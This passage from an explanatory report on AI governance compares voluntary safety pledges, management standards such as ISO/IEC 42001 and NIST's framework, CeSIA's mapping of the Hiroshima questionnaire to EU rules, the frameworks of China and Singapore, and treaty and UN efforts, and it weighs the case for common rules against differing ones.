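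The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force set them for four of its goals. By 31 December, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Missing this deadline carries no penalty, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and Reuters dates the minimum control standards to 31 January.

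Deadlines make a broken promise easy to see, because on 1 January a journalist can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is. But the companies have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the first contracts may not settle what the auditors should check. A company could meet the deadline by hiring a friendly consultant for a narrow task. The accord would be more useful if the January standards specified what auditors must be able to see, who may pay them, and whether they can publish their findings.

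Other governments and organisations have collected similar promises. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, which includes a promise of shutdown mechanisms. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, objected that it lacked effective enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). By early December, several developers had agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles, which came out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

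Anthropic and OpenAI therefore joined three sets of voluntary promises within about ten weeks. A new pledge can get companies used to an idea before a law requires it, as the Seoul commitments did with published frameworks. But each pledge gives a company another chance to look responsible without changing anything, and few pledges specify who will check compliance.

### Standards, certificates and contracts

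Customers can also impose duties, often using technical standards. Three general standards appear in many company documents and overlap with the instruments in the earlier sections.

**ISO/IEC 42001** (2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organisation controls its use of AI. The organisation must assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. An outside body can certify that the organisation meets the standard.

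**ISO/IEC 23894** (2023) explains how to apply the general risk standard ISO 31000 to AI. It helps staff with the details of risk assessment, but companies cannot be certified against it because it contains advice rather than requirements.

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It is free and voluntary, and NIST does not certify anyone. A 2024 supplement applies it to 12 risks that generative AI creates or worsens, including false answers and help with dangerous weapons.

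Buyers can make a voluntary standard binding on suppliers by requiring it in contracts. For example, a hospital group buying a chatbot might accept bids only from suppliers with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. If the winning supplier later loses its certificate, the hospitals can cancel the contract or seek any other remedy it allows. This works even if the supplier's country has no AI law, and large buyers such as governments can influence a whole market this way.

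Buyers can easily overlook the limits of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It covers how an organisation manages AI, so two certified developers may accept very different levels of risk, and neither has shown that its model gives safe medical advice. It may also cover only one department or product. The hospitals should ask what the certificate covers and test the chatbot on their own patients' questions. In the EU, the certificate does not bring the presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would.

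Legislators can also reward companies for following a standard. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company has a defence if it both discovers a violation through its own internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI supplement or another recognised framework.

General standards leave developers of large models much to work out. For example, NIST asks an organisation to decide and document its risk tolerance, but this advice has to suit both a bank that uses AI to sort emails and a developer whose model may help with weapons. Barrett, Newman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to fill this gap with the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI*, first published in 2023. A profile adapts a framework to a particular setting, and this one can be used with either the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 23894.

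The Berkeley profile adds guidance for each of NIST's categories. Its priority steps include setting thresholds for unacceptable risk, testing with red teams, and using the results to decide whether to go ahead. It also assigns work along the value chain. A developer should do the tasks for which it has the best information or ability, even if another firm will sell the finished product. In Tern's case, the developer would test for dangerous knowledge of biology, because the firms that build on Tern cannot see its training data. Those firms would test how their own products behave.

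This is a sensible division, and it gives a buyer more precise questions to ask than the general standards do. But nobody can certify a developer against the profile, and the developer still chooses its own thresholds. A contract could make the profile binding by naming the steps the developer must complete.

### How closely the Hiroshima questions match EU rules

A company that operates in several countries has to decide how much of its work for one framework it can reuse for another. In June 2026, CeSIA compared version 2.0 of the Hiroshima questionnaire with the AI Act and the EU Code. Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter reported on the OECD's blog that 80% of the questions dealt with matters that EU rules cover, and that 58% of those questions aligned strongly or partially with the rules.

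The second figure is a share of the first, so the share of all questions that align strongly or partly is:

0.80 × 0.58 = 0.464, or about 46%

In a questionnaire of 100 questions, about 46 would align strongly or partly with EU rules. About 34 would concern matters the EU covers but align less well, and 20 would have no EU counterpart.

The easiest EU evidence to reuse in a Hiroshima report should be basic facts, such as who is responsible for risk or which outside groups tested a model.

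The figures are much weaker evidence of whether a company with a good Hiroshima report complies with EU law. CeSIA measured the share of the questionnaire that the EU rules cover, and the questionnaire may cover a very different share of the EU rules. For example, if the EU rules contained 200 separate requirements and each of the 46 aligned questions matched a different one, the questionnaire would address only 23% of the requirements.

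Two texts can also cover the same topic but require very different amounts of work. A developer may be able to answer a Hiroshima question about outside testing with a tick and a short explanation, but that would not satisfy the EU Code's rules on evaluators. Combining "strong" and "partial" alignment hides some of these differences.

### China and Singapore

Frameworks outside the G7 and the EU often name similar dangers but connect them to law differently. A Chinese standards committee, TC260, published version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. The framework separates risks within the technology, such as flawed training data, from risks in how people use it and from wider effects on society, such as job losses. Like the EU Code, it covers loss of control and help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

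The framework proposes grading risks by the setting in which people use a system, how capable it is, and how many people it reaches. This would identify some risks that measuring training compute would not. For example, a modest model that millions of people used for medical advice could rank above a more capable one in a research laboratory. But assigning these grades requires more judgement than counting the operations used in training, so two officials might classify the same system differently.

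The framework is not binding, but other Chinese rules are. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. TC260 also writes the technical standards that companies use in these assessments. A developer that prepared for a Chinese assessment would have some evidence useful to the AI Office, for instance on security. It would also have done much work that the EU does not require, because Chinese rules include controls on political content.

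Singapore relies more on guidance. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) covers nine areas, including accountability, data, testing, incident reporting and safety research. *From dialogue to delivery* (Russo, O'Connor and colleagues, 2026) describes how the country combines existing legislation with voluntary guidance and a set of testing tools called AI Verify, and updates its approach as it learns more. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations used the same nine areas in its 2025 guide to generative AI.

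| | EU Code | China's framework 2.0 | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main way to organise the work | Steps for managing systemic risks | Types of risk and measures against them | Nine areas of action |
| What decides how strict to be | Training compute, then the model's risks | Setting, capability and reach | Mostly the organisation's own judgement |
| Source of legal force | AI Act | Separate binding rules for AI services | Existing laws, such as those on data protection |

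Singapore can change its guidance quickly when a test proves unreliable, but it would have little power over Tern's developer if the developer ignored the guidance and no existing law applied. Singapore has reduced duplicated work by showing companies which parts of AI Verify and NIST's framework correspond. Like CeSIA's mapping, this comparison helps staff find evidence they already have, but someone still has to judge whether that evidence is good enough.

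### The Council of Europe convention and the UN process

A treaty could give common rules more force than any of these texts. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024, and early signatories included the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States. Signing shows political support, but a state is bound only if it ratifies the convention. The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. It had not reached that number by autumn 2025.

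The convention would require governments to make sure that organisations identify, assess and reduce the risks AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. HUDERIA is one way to do this. The duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each state can apply these duties or address the risks by other means. A country could therefore ratify the convention and change little about how it treats developers such as OpenAI or DeepSeek.

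The United Nations includes countries that belong to neither the OECD nor the Council of Europe. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel assesses evidence without recommending particular policies, and the Dialogue lets governments and others discuss their approaches. Neither can make binding rules or inspect a company.

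Uuk reports that Virkkunen has said the EU is pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN, partly because incidents such as the Hugging Face attack often cross borders. The civil society groups behind the open letter support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Its name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators but cannot issue binding orders. A similar body for AI could help regulators compare what they know, even if the largest countries refused to accept common limits.

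### Common rules or different ones?

Companies spend more time on compliance when rules differ between countries. Tern's developer might have to prepare a Model Report for Brussels, a security assessment for China and a Hiroshima report for everyone else, all from the same test results. A large developer can manage the extra work, but a small one may leave a market. Different definitions of an incident also make it harder to connect related cases, which is the problem the OECD's common reporting framework is meant to solve. A country with stricter rules may also worry that developers will release their models elsewhere first, which gives it a reason to weaken those rules.

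The strongest reason to keep some differences is that nobody yet knows which rules work best, and if everyone uses the same test, its mistakes are repeated everywhere. Suppose three governments each use a test that misses a particular danger 20% of the time. If they use the same test, all three miss the danger in 20% of cases, but if they use different tests whose errors are independent, all three miss it in only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of cases. Real tests often share weaknesses, so the benefit would be smaller, but even one different test might catch a danger the others miss.

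Negotiators may also agree only on what the least willing government will accept. A global standard that required developers only to publish a framework could make it harder for the EU to defend its stricter requirements. Some differences also reflect political values. European and Chinese officials might agree on how to test whether a model helps people make a virus, but they are unlikely to agree on what it may say about their governments.

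Governments could get most of the savings without adopting identical laws. They could use the same definitions, the same format for incident reports and the same basic description of a test, including the model version, the time testers had and what they found. Each regulator could then ask for additional tests and set its own limit. Tern's developer would describe its hacking test once, and officials in Brussels, Sacramento and Singapore could still reach different decisions about whether the model was safe enough to release.
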